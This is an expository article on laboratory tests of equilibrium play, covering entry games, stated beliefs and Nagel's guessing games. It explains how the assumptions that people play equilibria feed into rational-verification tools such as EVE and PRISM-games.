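# How people depart from equilibrium play in experiments, and what this means for formal verification

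## Games, equilibrium and how experiments test them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Most of its predictions are based on equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In behavioural game theory, researchers test these predictions by having people play games in a laboratory, paying them according to the rules of the game, and comparing their choices with the prediction. This comparison now matters outside economics because some methods of formal verification, which prove mathematically that a system has the properties its designers want, assume that the people in the system play an equilibrium.

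The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether the theory predicts how people behave. People may not play a strategy even when it is rational to choose it. Experiments mainly test the theory's predictions, and a proof about a system that includes people depends mainly on whether those predictions are accurate.

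### Two small games

In a game, each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation that could come up. Once every player has chosen a strategy, the game has an outcome, and each player's payoff is a number that measures how much that outcome is worth to them.

The table below shows a small game that goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten, in the version used in *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023). A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market. The firm already there, the incumbent, decides whether to fight (with a price war, for example) or acquiesce. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell lists the entrant's payoff first.

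| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The entrant's best choice depends on its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the incumbent's strategies. Suppose it believes the incumbent will fight with probability *q*. Staying out gives it 2. Entering gives it 0 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3(1 − *q*), so entering is better whenever *q* is below one third. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given its belief about what the others will do.

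The incumbent's problem is easier because the incumbent can solve it without forming any belief about the entrant. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 from either fighting or acquiescing. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing. Fighting is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better.

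A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the other, the entrant stays out because it gets 2 by doing so and would get 0 by entering against an incumbent that fights. The incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight, since the entrant never enters.

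The second equilibrium relies on a threat that the incumbent has no reason to carry out if the entrant moves first and the incumbent sees the move. Once the entrant has entered, the incumbent gets 1 by acquiescing and 0 by fighting. To exclude such empty threats, game theorists use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of the game. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is entry followed by acquiescence.

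In a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, backward induction finds these equilibria. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe the procedure as finding the best choice at each of the last moves, treating those choices as settled, and going back one step to do the same. A longer version of the entry game illustrates the procedure.

1. The entrant stays out, and the game ends at 2, 2. Or it enters.
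2. The incumbent acquiesces, and the game ends at 3, 1. Or it fights.
3. The entrant pulls out, for 1, 2. Or it holds on, for 0, 0.

At the third move, the entrant pulls out because that gives it 1 rather than 0. The incumbent expects this, so it fights and gets 2 rather than the 1 it would get from acquiescing. The entrant expects the fight and stays out, which gives it 2 rather than 1, so adding the third move reverses the prediction.

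The longer game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant enters, planning to hold on through any fight, and the incumbent gives way. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because holding on would leave the entrant a point worse off if there were a fight. But the incumbent does better to give way if it thinks the entrant is more likely than not to hold on, and the entrant does better to enter if it thinks the incumbent is more likely than not to give way. Each step back from the end of the game adds a belief about another player's reasoning, and the subgame-perfect prediction fails if any of these beliefs fails.

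### Best responses and correct beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, people best-respond to their beliefs, and their beliefs are correct. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) call a player rational if the player maximises utility given their own beliefs, even mistaken ones. They observe that if all the players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others are choosing, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, but that rationality without this knowledge does not guarantee one.

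Aumann and Brandenburger prove that when two players are each unsure what the other will do, their beliefs form an equilibrium if both know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs. With three or more players, their theorem also requires that the players start from the same prior probabilities and that everyone's beliefs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because people can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

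The handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory* sums up the textbook reading of equilibrium as "rationality plus correct beliefs" and concludes that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour. Something else has to make players' beliefs correct, and experience with the same game is an obvious candidate.

A person's choices alone don't show whether they acted on a false belief or failed to act on a true one. Suppose the entrant in the table's entry game stays out, although the incumbent would have acquiesced. The entrant may have put the chance of a fight above one third, in which case staying out was a best response to a false belief. Or it may have expected acquiescence and stayed out anyway. Better information about the incumbent would correct the first mistake but not the second. To tell them apart, experimenters ask people what they expect their opponents to do, and pay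 them more for accurate answers.

Players often fail to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven earlier studies, in which 52 to 89 per cent of choices were best responses to the player's stated belief. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent with two options and 33 per cent with three. The lowest figure comes from *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker, 2008), in which people played 14 games with three strategies for each player. Their stated beliefs revealed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did.

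Wolff and Folli ran an experiment that removed most of the strategic difficulty. Each of the 55 participants chose one of four boxes and could win 7 euros if it differed from the box that a randomly drawn person had picked in an earlier session. Before choosing, they saw anything from none to all 360 of the earlier choices. About 68 per cent of their choices were best responses to the beliefs they reported, and showing them more data did not raise the rate. Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people hold no settled belief and make a new guess whenever they need one. In a follow-up, they asked for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, and often got two different answers. Some apparent failures to best-respond may therefore arise because the belief changed between the choice and the report.

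People's beliefs about their opponents can also be wrong. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) studied six two-by-two games in which one player gains by matching the other and the other gains by not matching. They changed one payoff from game to game and had 110 people state a belief and choose an action five times per game. People correctly predicted the direction in which opponents' behaviour would shift when the payoff changed, but their beliefs about its level were biased. One person's stated beliefs about the same game spanned 23 percentage points on average. In the same games, best-response rates were 64 per cent for players whose own payoffs were lopsided and 85 per cent for those whose payoffs were symmetric.

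A wrong belief need not lead to a wrong choice. The entrant in the table should enter whether it thinks the chance of a fight is 5 or 30 per cent. In Goeree and García-Pola's games, 78 per cent of stated beliefs implied the same best option as the opponents' actual behaviour. An error in belief is more likely to change the choice near a threshold, such as the one-third chance of a fight in the entry game.

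### How a game experiment works

In most of these experiments, participants, usually university students, sit at partitioned computers, read instructions, and play a game against other people in the room. *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) lists four practices that distinguish economists' experiments from psychologists': a precise script, repeated trials, pay that depends on performance, and a ban on deceiving participants.

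Experimenters pay **real money** to control what participants want, because a payoff table can predict play only if its numbers are the players' actual payoffs. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, traces the standard method to Vernon Smith's 1976 work, which attached cash to each outcome so that the experimenter would know what every choice was worth. Friedman and Ward made each point in the table worth a 1% chance of $10, so that risk aversion would not distort the payoffs. They paid for a few randomly drawn rounds, each from a different game, so that participants could not hedge one decision against another. Participants earned $19.50 on average for about 75 minutes.

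Real payment changes behavior most when another motive would otherwise drive the choice. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, gives the example of splitting a sum with a stranger, who in one version can reject the split and leave both with nothing. When the money is real, people offer much more equal splits to a stranger who can reject than to one who can't. When it is hypothetical, the difference shrinks, presumably because looking generous costs nothing. Real payment does not remove other motives, though. Gneezy stresses that people also care about fairness and will give up earnings for it. A player who departs from the equilibrium calculated from the money payoffs may therefore be best-responding to payoffs that the experimenter did not include.

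Experimenters want participants to respond to the game as described. They usually write "Player A" and "choose X" so that participants' attitudes to firms or bribes, for example, don't affect their choices. They also avoid lying, because participants who suspect a trick may stop believing the payoffs or doubt that the opponent exists. However, abstract instructions may understate how strategically people can play in a setting they recognise. Gneezy cites experiments by Cooper and Kagel in which people played more strategically when the instructions used the terms "existing firm" and "entrant".

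**Anonymity** controls for players' relationships outside the game. Participants who cannot identify their opponents cannot take revenge on them or share winnings with them after the session. Nikiforakis (2010) cites removing peer pressure as one reason for putting partitions between computers.

**Random rematching** assigns players new opponents each round, which keeps every round close to a separate game. If the same two people met in every round, either could cooperate now in the hope of a reward later, and twenty rounds would make one long game with different equilibria. *M Equilibrium* (2018) used a stricter design in which no two people played the same game together more than once.

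**Comprehension checks** guard against counting a misunderstood rule as a departure from equilibrium. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), an auction experiment with 180 students in Abu Dhabi, participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could start, and then played five training rounds. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used a stricter check, in which participants were given their opponents' numbers, were allowed a calculator, and had to find the best reply. Since they didn't have to guess their opponents' numbers, a mistake on this task must be a failure to best respond rather than a wrong belief about opponents.

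Asking players to state their beliefs can change how they play. Friedman and Ward's participants first played without stating beliefs and then played while stating them, and the players with lopsided payoffs changed their choices between the two stages. Another 54 people played both stages without belief questions and showed no such change. The questions had apparently made some players think harder about their opponents. Best-response rates measured this way may therefore describe people who are somewhat more reflective than those who only play.

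### Initial play and play after experience

The remaining choice, whether to give **feedback**, determines what kind of behaviour an experiment measures. Initial play is how people play a game the first time, with no feedback. They rely on the rules, their own reasoning and their assumptions about strangers. If the experimenters report the result after each round, later choices also reflect what has worked and what opponents have done. A group can then drift to an equilibrium that none of its members could have worked out. Equilibrium play in round forty is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned their way to it. Later play is also hard to predict from a poor first choice.

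Experiments on initial play have to limit what people learn between rounds. Friedman and Ward gave no results until the end, even for practice rounds, and shuffled the games so that the same one never came up twice within three rounds. Earlier work by Weber had shown that people moved towards equilibrium over repeated rounds of a number-guessing game even without feedback. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports an experiment with six one-shot games in two blocks of three, also without feedback. Its main analysis covers only the first game of each block, because playing one game may teach people something about the next. Training rounds like those in the Abu Dhabi auctions make people more likely to understand the game, but the play that follows is no longer initial.

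Experience does not always change people's choices much. Friedman and Ward compared their subjects' choices with those in three studies where people had played a similar game 36 to 50 times in a row with feedback, and found no statistically significant difference. These were simple two-by-two games, so the result is weak evidence about longer or more complex ones.

For a system that includes people, the relevant kind of play depends on how often they face the situation. It may be a first choice, as when a driver sees an unfamiliar warning, or experienced play, as when a trader bids in the same auction every morning.

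Critics of laboratory games object that the participants are mostly students playing for small sums, and that the tasks are too artificial to resemble the decisions people make elsewhere. The strength of each objection depends on the game, and later sections discuss it alongside the relevant evidence.

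## What formal verification assumes about the people in a system

Model checking is the most successful automated method of formal verification. An engineer describes a system as a finite set of states, with arrows for the possible steps between them. Every path along the arrows is a possible run of the system. Where several arrows leave a state, the next step depends on a choice by some component or on input from outside. The engineer also writes a property that every run should have, usually in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". A program then checks all the runs and either confirms that each has the property or returns one that doesn't.

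People's actions are part of a system's outside input, and the most cautious approach is to allow for anything they might do. The doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2024–25) gives the example of a hospital lift that must eventually reach every requested floor, even if a child keeps pressing the button for floor 1. The engineer can treat this as a game between the lift and an opponent whose only aim is to make the lift fail. If the lift can always win, it will meet this requirement however people behave.

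This standard is too strict for a self-driving car. In Brice's example, the car's first priority is to kill nobody, and its second is to reach its destination in a reasonable time. If all the other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the car's best strategy is to stay in the garage. A proof that the car is safe on the road has to assume that other drivers won't do some of the things they could do.

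A verifier can give each person in the system a goal and consider only behaviour that serves it. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) defends this approach by arguing that a detailed model of how a human operator acts is often too complex to build, but engineers can often say what the operator is trying to achieve. To get from goals to actions, they use game theory. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach in which a safety proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings. Such a model of people is part of that world model.

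### Rational verification

Rational verification means checking whether a property holds in every (or some) outcome the players could reach in equilibrium. Brice defines it for games on graphs. A token moves along arrows from state to state, and each state belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow when the token is there. A history is the sequence of states so far, and a play is the whole infinite sequence. Each player *i* has a payoff function μᵢ, which assigns a number to every play. A goal in temporal logic is a special case, with a payoff of 1 if the play satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.

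One player is the system, which Brice calls Leader. Its strategy is a program the engineer has already written. The other players are free to choose, so the definition of equilibrium applies only to them. Let σ be a set of strategies, one per player, and let μᵢ(σ) be the payoff of player *i* when everyone follows σ.

- σ is a **leader-fixed Nash equilibrium** if, for every player *i* except Leader and every alternative strategy σᵢ′, μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) ≤ μᵢ(σ). Here σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies, which stay the same.
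- σ is a **leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium** if the same condition holds for the rest of the game after every history.

The engineer also sets a threshold *t*. The program passes if Leader's payoff is greater than *t* in every leader-fixed equilibrium that contains the program. For example, if a safe run is worth 1 and a crash 0, a threshold of one half means that the program passes only if no such equilibrium leads to a crash.

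The equilibrium condition can leave out Leader, the system, because a program runs as written even where a different program would do better. But the other players have to respond to this particular program. In Bruyère and colleagues' model, the system announces its strategy at the start and never changes it. In practice, people would have to know how the system will behave or predict it correctly.

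The choice of equilibrium can decide whether a system passes verification. In one of Brice's examples, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy can sign a document, and both earn money only if both sign. Suppose a system works safely only if both sign. It passes under subgame-perfect equilibrium, because Barthélémy earns money by signing once Adélaïde has signed, and she signs because she expects this. The system fails under Nash equilibrium, which also allows both to plan never to sign, since neither can gain by changing their own plan alone. A stricter definition of rationality leaves fewer equilibria to check and makes the property easier to prove, but the proof then depends on Adélaïde trusting Barthélémy to sign.

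To run the check, Brice builds the program into the graph, which leaves Leader with no choices. If the engineer has left details of the program open, an extra player called Demon fills them in. Demon's payoff is always zero, so it has no reason to avoid a harmful version. The last step is to search for an equilibrium in which Leader gets *t* or less, and the program fails if there is one.

Some researchers also use the name "rational verification" for checking whether at least one equilibrium has a property. This gives a much weaker guarantee, because people may play a different equilibrium that lacks the property.

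### What the tools take in and return

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, present the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a tool that checks Nash equilibria. The user gives it three things:

1. a model of the system, in which rules state what each agent may do under which conditions
2. a goal for each agent, in temporal logic
3. a claim about the whole system, also in temporal logic.

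EVE checks whether the system has a Nash equilibrium and whether the claim holds in some or in every equilibrium. It can also produce a set of equilibrium strategies.

Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE on a protocol for servers that hold copies of the same data. At each step, a server either serves clients or "gossips" (exchanges updates with other servers). Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often, and after gossiping with a partner it goes back to serving. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server serves clients infinitely often. This check took 0.08 seconds with two servers and 336 seconds with six, but with seven it had not finished after two hours.

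In another test, two agents started at opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each had to cross to the other side. The safety claim was that they would never be on the same square at the same time. Gutierrez and colleagues checked whether at least one equilibrium satisfied this claim. A positive answer means that the agents can avoid each other without either having a reason to change its route. They could still collide, because each agent's goal is only to arrive, so two routes that collide halfway and still reach the right corners are also an equilibrium. To make the claim hold in every equilibrium, the engineer would have to change the rules or add avoiding collisions to the agents' goals.

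The agents in these tests are software, which a programmer can design to pursue a stated goal as well as possible. When the agents are people, researchers need evidence to establish what their goals are and how well they pursue them.

PRISM-games is a tool for checking models of systems that involve chance and in which players may move at the same time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended it to handle equilibria. The user supplies a model, divides the players into two groups and gives each group an objective, such as a high probability of some event or a high expected reward. The tool searches for subgame-perfect equilibria between the two groups and selects one with the highest combined payoff. It returns the equilibrium strategies and either their combined payoff or whether that payoff meets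 a bound the user has set.

In one example, two users share a wireless channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, the signals interfere and get through only with a certain probability. If each user wants only to get a message through, then in the best equilibria one user waits while the other transmits, and both messages arrive. If each wants to be among the first to get a message through, then in the only best equilibrium both transmit immediately. An engineer who is wrong about what the users want would therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

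Even if the goals are right, the users have to agree on who goes first, because there are two equally good equilibria, one for each order. If each user expects the other to wait, both transmit at once and the signals interfere.

PRISM-games can also give results that are too optimistic, because it considers only the best equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a game between one player and a coalition of two others. If everyone cooperates, the player gets 6 and the coalition 9. If nobody does, they get 2 and 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, because cooperating helps only if the others do it too. A requirement that the total be at least 10 would pass because the best equilibrium yields 15, even though a group that failed to cooperate would get 6.

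Few other tools for games with chance events handle equilibria. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compares the speed of several tools on the only class of problems they all supported, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper reports that PRISM-games has since added correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. It lists better support for specifying equilibria as future work.

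Computation is also a limit. With goals in the temporal logic that EVE uses, even deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential. The problem is easier when each player has the simpler goal of maximizing long-run average payoff. Brice shows that rational verification is then coNP-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means a program can quickly confirm a "no" answer if given the right evidence, here a compact description of a harmful equilibrium. For energy games, in which players must keep a resource from running out, Brice proves that no algorithm can solve the problem in all cases.

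### What each kind of rationality requires of people

In a Nash equilibrium, each person's strategy is a best response to what the others will actually do. Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, object that this assumes too much, because each player has to know the others' strategies completely. This is especially demanding in a game on a graph, where a strategy specifies a move after every possible history. To know that cutting in has no benefit, a driver has to know how the others would react, even if nobody ever cuts in.

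Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, described in the first section, replaces knowledge of strategies with conditions on beliefs. A road has more than two drivers, so the stricter version for three or more players applies. It requires drivers to have shared prior probabilities and common knowledge of everyone's beliefs. If either condition fails, the engineer loses one reason to expect equilibrium behaviour, but the system may still be safe, because people can reach an equilibrium without these conditions.

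Subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires everyone's plan to be a best response to everyone else's after any history, including one that only a mistake could have produced. If a driver has just done something foolish, the other drivers must still correctly expect that driver to act sensibly from then on.

People's responses are **Pareto-optimal** if no other available outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Bruyère and colleagues define rationality this way for people who cooperate and agree on trade-offs, and use Nash equilibrium for people who act independently and selfishly.

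The two definitions can lead to opposite predictions, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Brice's version, two prisoners each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both deny. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 10 years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess. This is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, since both would be better off if both denied. A proof that covers one kind of rationality may therefore cover none of the behaviour expected under the other. An engineer who is unsure whether people will cooperate would have to check both.

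Nakanishi and colleagues propose **common knowledge of rationality** as the alternative, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, and so on. Their model contains a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies a strategy for every player. A player knows a fact if it is true in every world that the player cannot distinguish from the actual one, and is rational if no other strategy would be better given what the player knows. The verification problem is to check whether the property holds for every set of strategies compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

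*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose action 1, 1 each if both choose action 2, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose that each knows only their own choice, and that one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, each hoping for a match. Both can be rational, and this can be common knowledge, but they get nothing, and their choices are not a Nash equilibrium. Checking only Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises would miss this outcome.

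A proof based on common knowledge of rationality covers more behaviour than one based on Nash equilibrium. It has to cover every Nash equilibrium, because players might happen to know each other's strategies, and it covers other behaviour as well. But the model still rules out false beliefs, because the worlds that a player considers possible always include the actual one. A driver may be unsure whether another car will stop, but can't be certain that it will stop when it won't.

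The wider check is also harder to compute. Even though Nakanishi and colleagues restrict it to strategies that depend only on the current state, their upper bound for the general problem allows exponential time, while the corresponding Nash problem is in a much lower complexity class.

Brandl and Brandt need weaker assumptions, but their main result covers only two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They start from the set of actions that are plausible for each player and impose two conditions:

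- **Rationality:** all of a player's plausible actions are best responses to one and the same belief about the opponent.
- **Inheritance:** plausible actions remain plausible if the players drop implausible ones from the game.

For almost all zero-sum games, these conditions hold only if the plausible actions are exactly the ones that players use with positive probability in the Nash equilibrium. The central step of the proof starts by removing the column player's implausible actions. By inheritance, the row player's plausible actions remain plausible, so by rationality they are all best responses to a single belief about the column player's plausible actions. The same argument with the roles reversed gives a belief about the row player's plausible actions. Each belief puts weight only on actions that are best responses to the other, so the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

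Neither player needs to know that the other is rational, but both must understand that inheritance holds. The result determines which actions people might choose but not how often they choose them, so it cannot support a claim about the probability of an accident.

Brandl and Brandt's result has a narrow use in verification. If the system and a person have directly opposed interests, the engineer can look for a strategy that works against any behaviour, and so needs no theory of the person. The result is more useful where a system serves two people who compete with each other, as when an auction site has two bidders whose interests are exactly opposed. Brandl and Brandt show that in games that are not zero-sum, several solutions may satisfy their conditions, or none, even when the game has only one Nash equilibrium.

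### The temptation of chaos

A program passes rational verification if no equilibrium breaks the threshold, so it also passes if there are no equilibria. Brice calls this problem the temptation of chaos.

Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, pass a turn back and forth and care only about their average payoff per round in the long run. If Anna stops, both get 1 from then on. If Ben stops, both get 2. If they keep passing for ever, Anna gets 0 and Ben gets 3. This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they choose without randomising:

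- If Anna is going to stop on her next turn, Ben prefers to stop first and get 2.
- If Ben is about to stop, Anna prefers to pass and get 2 instead of 1.
- If Anna always passes, Ben never stops, because he gets 3.
- If Ben never stops, Anna stops, because she would otherwise get 0.

Some games have no equilibrium because, whatever the plan, some player has a reason to change it. In Brice's example of such a game, the system has no moves and always receives 0, yet it passes the test for a payoff greater than 1 because there is no equilibrium to serve as a counterexample.

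Brice proposes checking the responses that are as rational as possible. If no exact equilibrium exists, the engineer uses an epsilon-equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount epsilon by deviating, choosing the smallest epsilon for which one exists. In Brice's example the smallest epsilon is 1, and the system then fails the check, as it should.

In the types of game Brice studies, a fixed program with finite memory can pass in this way only under subgame-perfect equilibrium with long-run average payoffs. The danger is greater when an algorithm designs the program. With unlimited memory, a program could offer people more the longer they wait, but nothing if they wait forever. No response would be best, because people could always get more by waiting a little longer. An algorithm searching for a program that passes could choose this one because it leaves people without a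 rational response.

Whether an equilibrium exists can also depend on what the model allows players to observe. Gutierrez and colleagues tested a three-player game in which the tool EVE found a Nash equilibrium and two other tools found none. EVE's players could react to one another's actions, while players in the other tools could react only to the resulting states. Because the game has no equilibrium under the other tools' definition of a strategy, any claim about "every equilibrium" would be true there, including a claim that the system always crashes. An engineer should therefore confirm that an equilibrium exists before relying on a claim about all of them.

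### The six assumptions

A proof by rational verification applies to a real system only if the people in it behave as the model predicts. The methods above justify that prediction with different combinations of six assumptions:

1. **People best-respond to their beliefs.** They choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what they think the others and the system will do.
2. **Those beliefs are correct.** This includes beliefs about the system's program and, where there are several equilibria, about which one the others are playing.
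3. **Rationality is common knowledge.** Everyone is rational, everyone knows it, and so on without end.
4. **Choices stay optimal after every history.** People still respond optimally after a mistake or a surprise.
5. **The goals written into the model are the ones people pursue.**
6. **None of this changes when another player is a machine.** The definitions treat the system's program as one more strategy to respond to, so people must reason about it as well as they reason about one another.

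Verification against every possible behaviour, as in the example of the lift, needs none of these. The table shows what the other methods need.

| Assumption | Nash | Subgame-perfect | Pareto-optimal | Common knowledge of rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best response | Yes | Yes | No, people optimise jointly | Yes |
| 2. Correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes, about the system and the joint plan | In part: people may be unsure but not wrong |
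| 3. Common knowledge of rationality | No | Only if people must find the equilibrium by reasoning | No | Yes |
| 4. Optimal after every history | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Correct goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Same with machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry for subgame-perfect equilibrium under assumption 3 depends on how people come to play it. People who have learned from experience what happens after each move don't need to know anything about one another's rationality. Those facing the situation for the first time have to rely on backward induction, which in a finite game requires only a limited number of beliefs about how the others reason. Common knowledge of rationality is enough for games of any length.

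## Guessing games: how many steps ahead people reason

The first three assumptions concern what people believe about one another and whether they act on those beliefs. Experimenters often test them with a number-guessing game called the beauty contest. Every player chooses a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' choices. The target is *p* times the average of all the numbers. Everyone knows the value of *p*, which is usually two thirds. The player closest to the target wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it.

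The name "beauty contest" comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described newspaper competitions in which readers won by picking the face closest to the average preference of all the competitors. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* traces the number game to Alain Ledoux, its forgotten inventor. He was among the more than 6,000 chess players who took part in an online version of it.

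### The equilibrium and the levels

The average can't be above 100, so with *p* = 2/3 the target can't be above 66.7. Guesses above 66.7 are dominated, and a rational player can rule them out. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects nobody to guess above 66.7. The target is then at most two thirds of 66.7, so the player can rule out guesses above 44.4. If the player thinks the others have reasoned this far too, the limit falls to 29.6.

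Each further round multiplies the limit by two thirds and requires one more layer of belief about other people's rationality. Twelve rounds bring the limit below 1, and only zero survives every round. So if rationality is common knowledge (assumption 3), everyone guesses zero.

Everyone guessing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the highest guess in some equilibrium were 30. The average would be at most 30 and the target at most 20, so whoever guessed 30 would have a better chance of winning with a lower number. The same argument works for any highest guess above 0. If the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone guessing 1 is an equilibrium too, because the target is then about 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

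The **level-k model** describes players who stop after a few steps of reasoning. Level-0 players choose without strategy, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

| *k* | Highest guess left after *k* rounds of elimination | Guess of a level-*k* player |
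|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 |

The last column is for a large group, where one person's guess hardly changes the average. In a group of 17, a level-1 player who accounted for their own guess's effect on the average would choose 32.7.

Every player above level 0 best-responds to a belief, so the model keeps assumption 1. It drops assumption 2 because that belief is wrong unless the other players are all one level below that player.

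A single guess is weak evidence about assumption 3. A guess of 33.3 survives two rounds of elimination, so someone who is rational and believes the others are rational might choose it. But a level-1 player makes the same guess while believing everyone else picks at random.

### What people guess the first time

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports a classroom experiment with ten groups of 15 to 18 people, who sat far apart and could not talk. Three groups played with *p* = 1/2, four with *p* = 2/3 and three with *p* = 4/3. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), and the others got nothing. Each group played four rounds. Nagel wrote all the chosen numbers on the blackboard after each round, so only the first round measures initial play.

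| *p* | Average first guess | Target | Level-1 guess | Level-2 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

Nobody in the groups with *p* below 1 guessed zero, and only 6 per cent guessed below 10. Almost half of the guesses in these groups were close to the level-1 or level-2 number. In all ten groups, no more than 10 per cent of guesses were at level 3 or higher. When *p* was below 1, the level-2 guess was close to the target, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero would have done worse than one who stopped at level 2.

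Nagel chose *p* = 2/3 partly to find out where people start their reasoning. With *p* = 1/2, starting from either 100 or 50 leads through 50, 25 and 12.5. With *p* = 2/3, someone who eliminates dominated guesses starts from 100 and gets 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, while someone who starts from 50, the middle of the range, gets 33.3 and 22.2. First guesses clustered around the numbers reached from 50, which suggests that most people were not eliminating dominated guesses.

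However, few people made guesses that the first step of elimination rules out. With *p* = 2/3, 10 per cent guessed above 67, compared with about a third if they had guessed at random. Nagel points out that people may have ruled out these dominated guesses deliberately, or they may have started from a number such as 50 and never considered guesses that high.

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) also found that step-by-step best responses describe people's choices better than equilibrium does. They estimated how many people were at each level by assuming that everyone thinks the others are exactly one level below them. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, object that the estimates depend heavily on this assumption. If people differ in how highly they rate themselves against the others, the same guesses imply quite different numbers of people at each level.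 The clusters of guesses are therefore better evidence than any exact count of level-1 and level-2 players.

### Newspaper readers and game theorists

The students in Nagel's groups had about five minutes to think and little money at stake. Nagel and colleagues compared them with readers who entered contests in three publications, and who had one or two weeks and could win much more. Richard Thaler ran the contest in the *Financial Times*, Bosch-Domènech and Nagel ran one in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, and Selten and Nagel ran one in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. All three contests used *p* = 2/3.

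| Contest | Entries | Prize | Average guess | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | Two business-class return tickets to New York or Chicago | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | About $800 | 25.5 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum* | 2,728 | About $600 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The most popular guesses in all three contests were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium. On average, 13 per cent of readers chose the equilibrium. The best guess was close to the level-3 guess in *Spektrum* and within about two points of it in the other two contests.

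These contests were less controlled than a laboratory experiment. Some readers organised friends to enter 100 to push up the average, and some sent several entries. The *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, which may have pulled guesses down. But Nagel and colleagues found no statistical difference between the British and German entries once they set aside guesses above 50.

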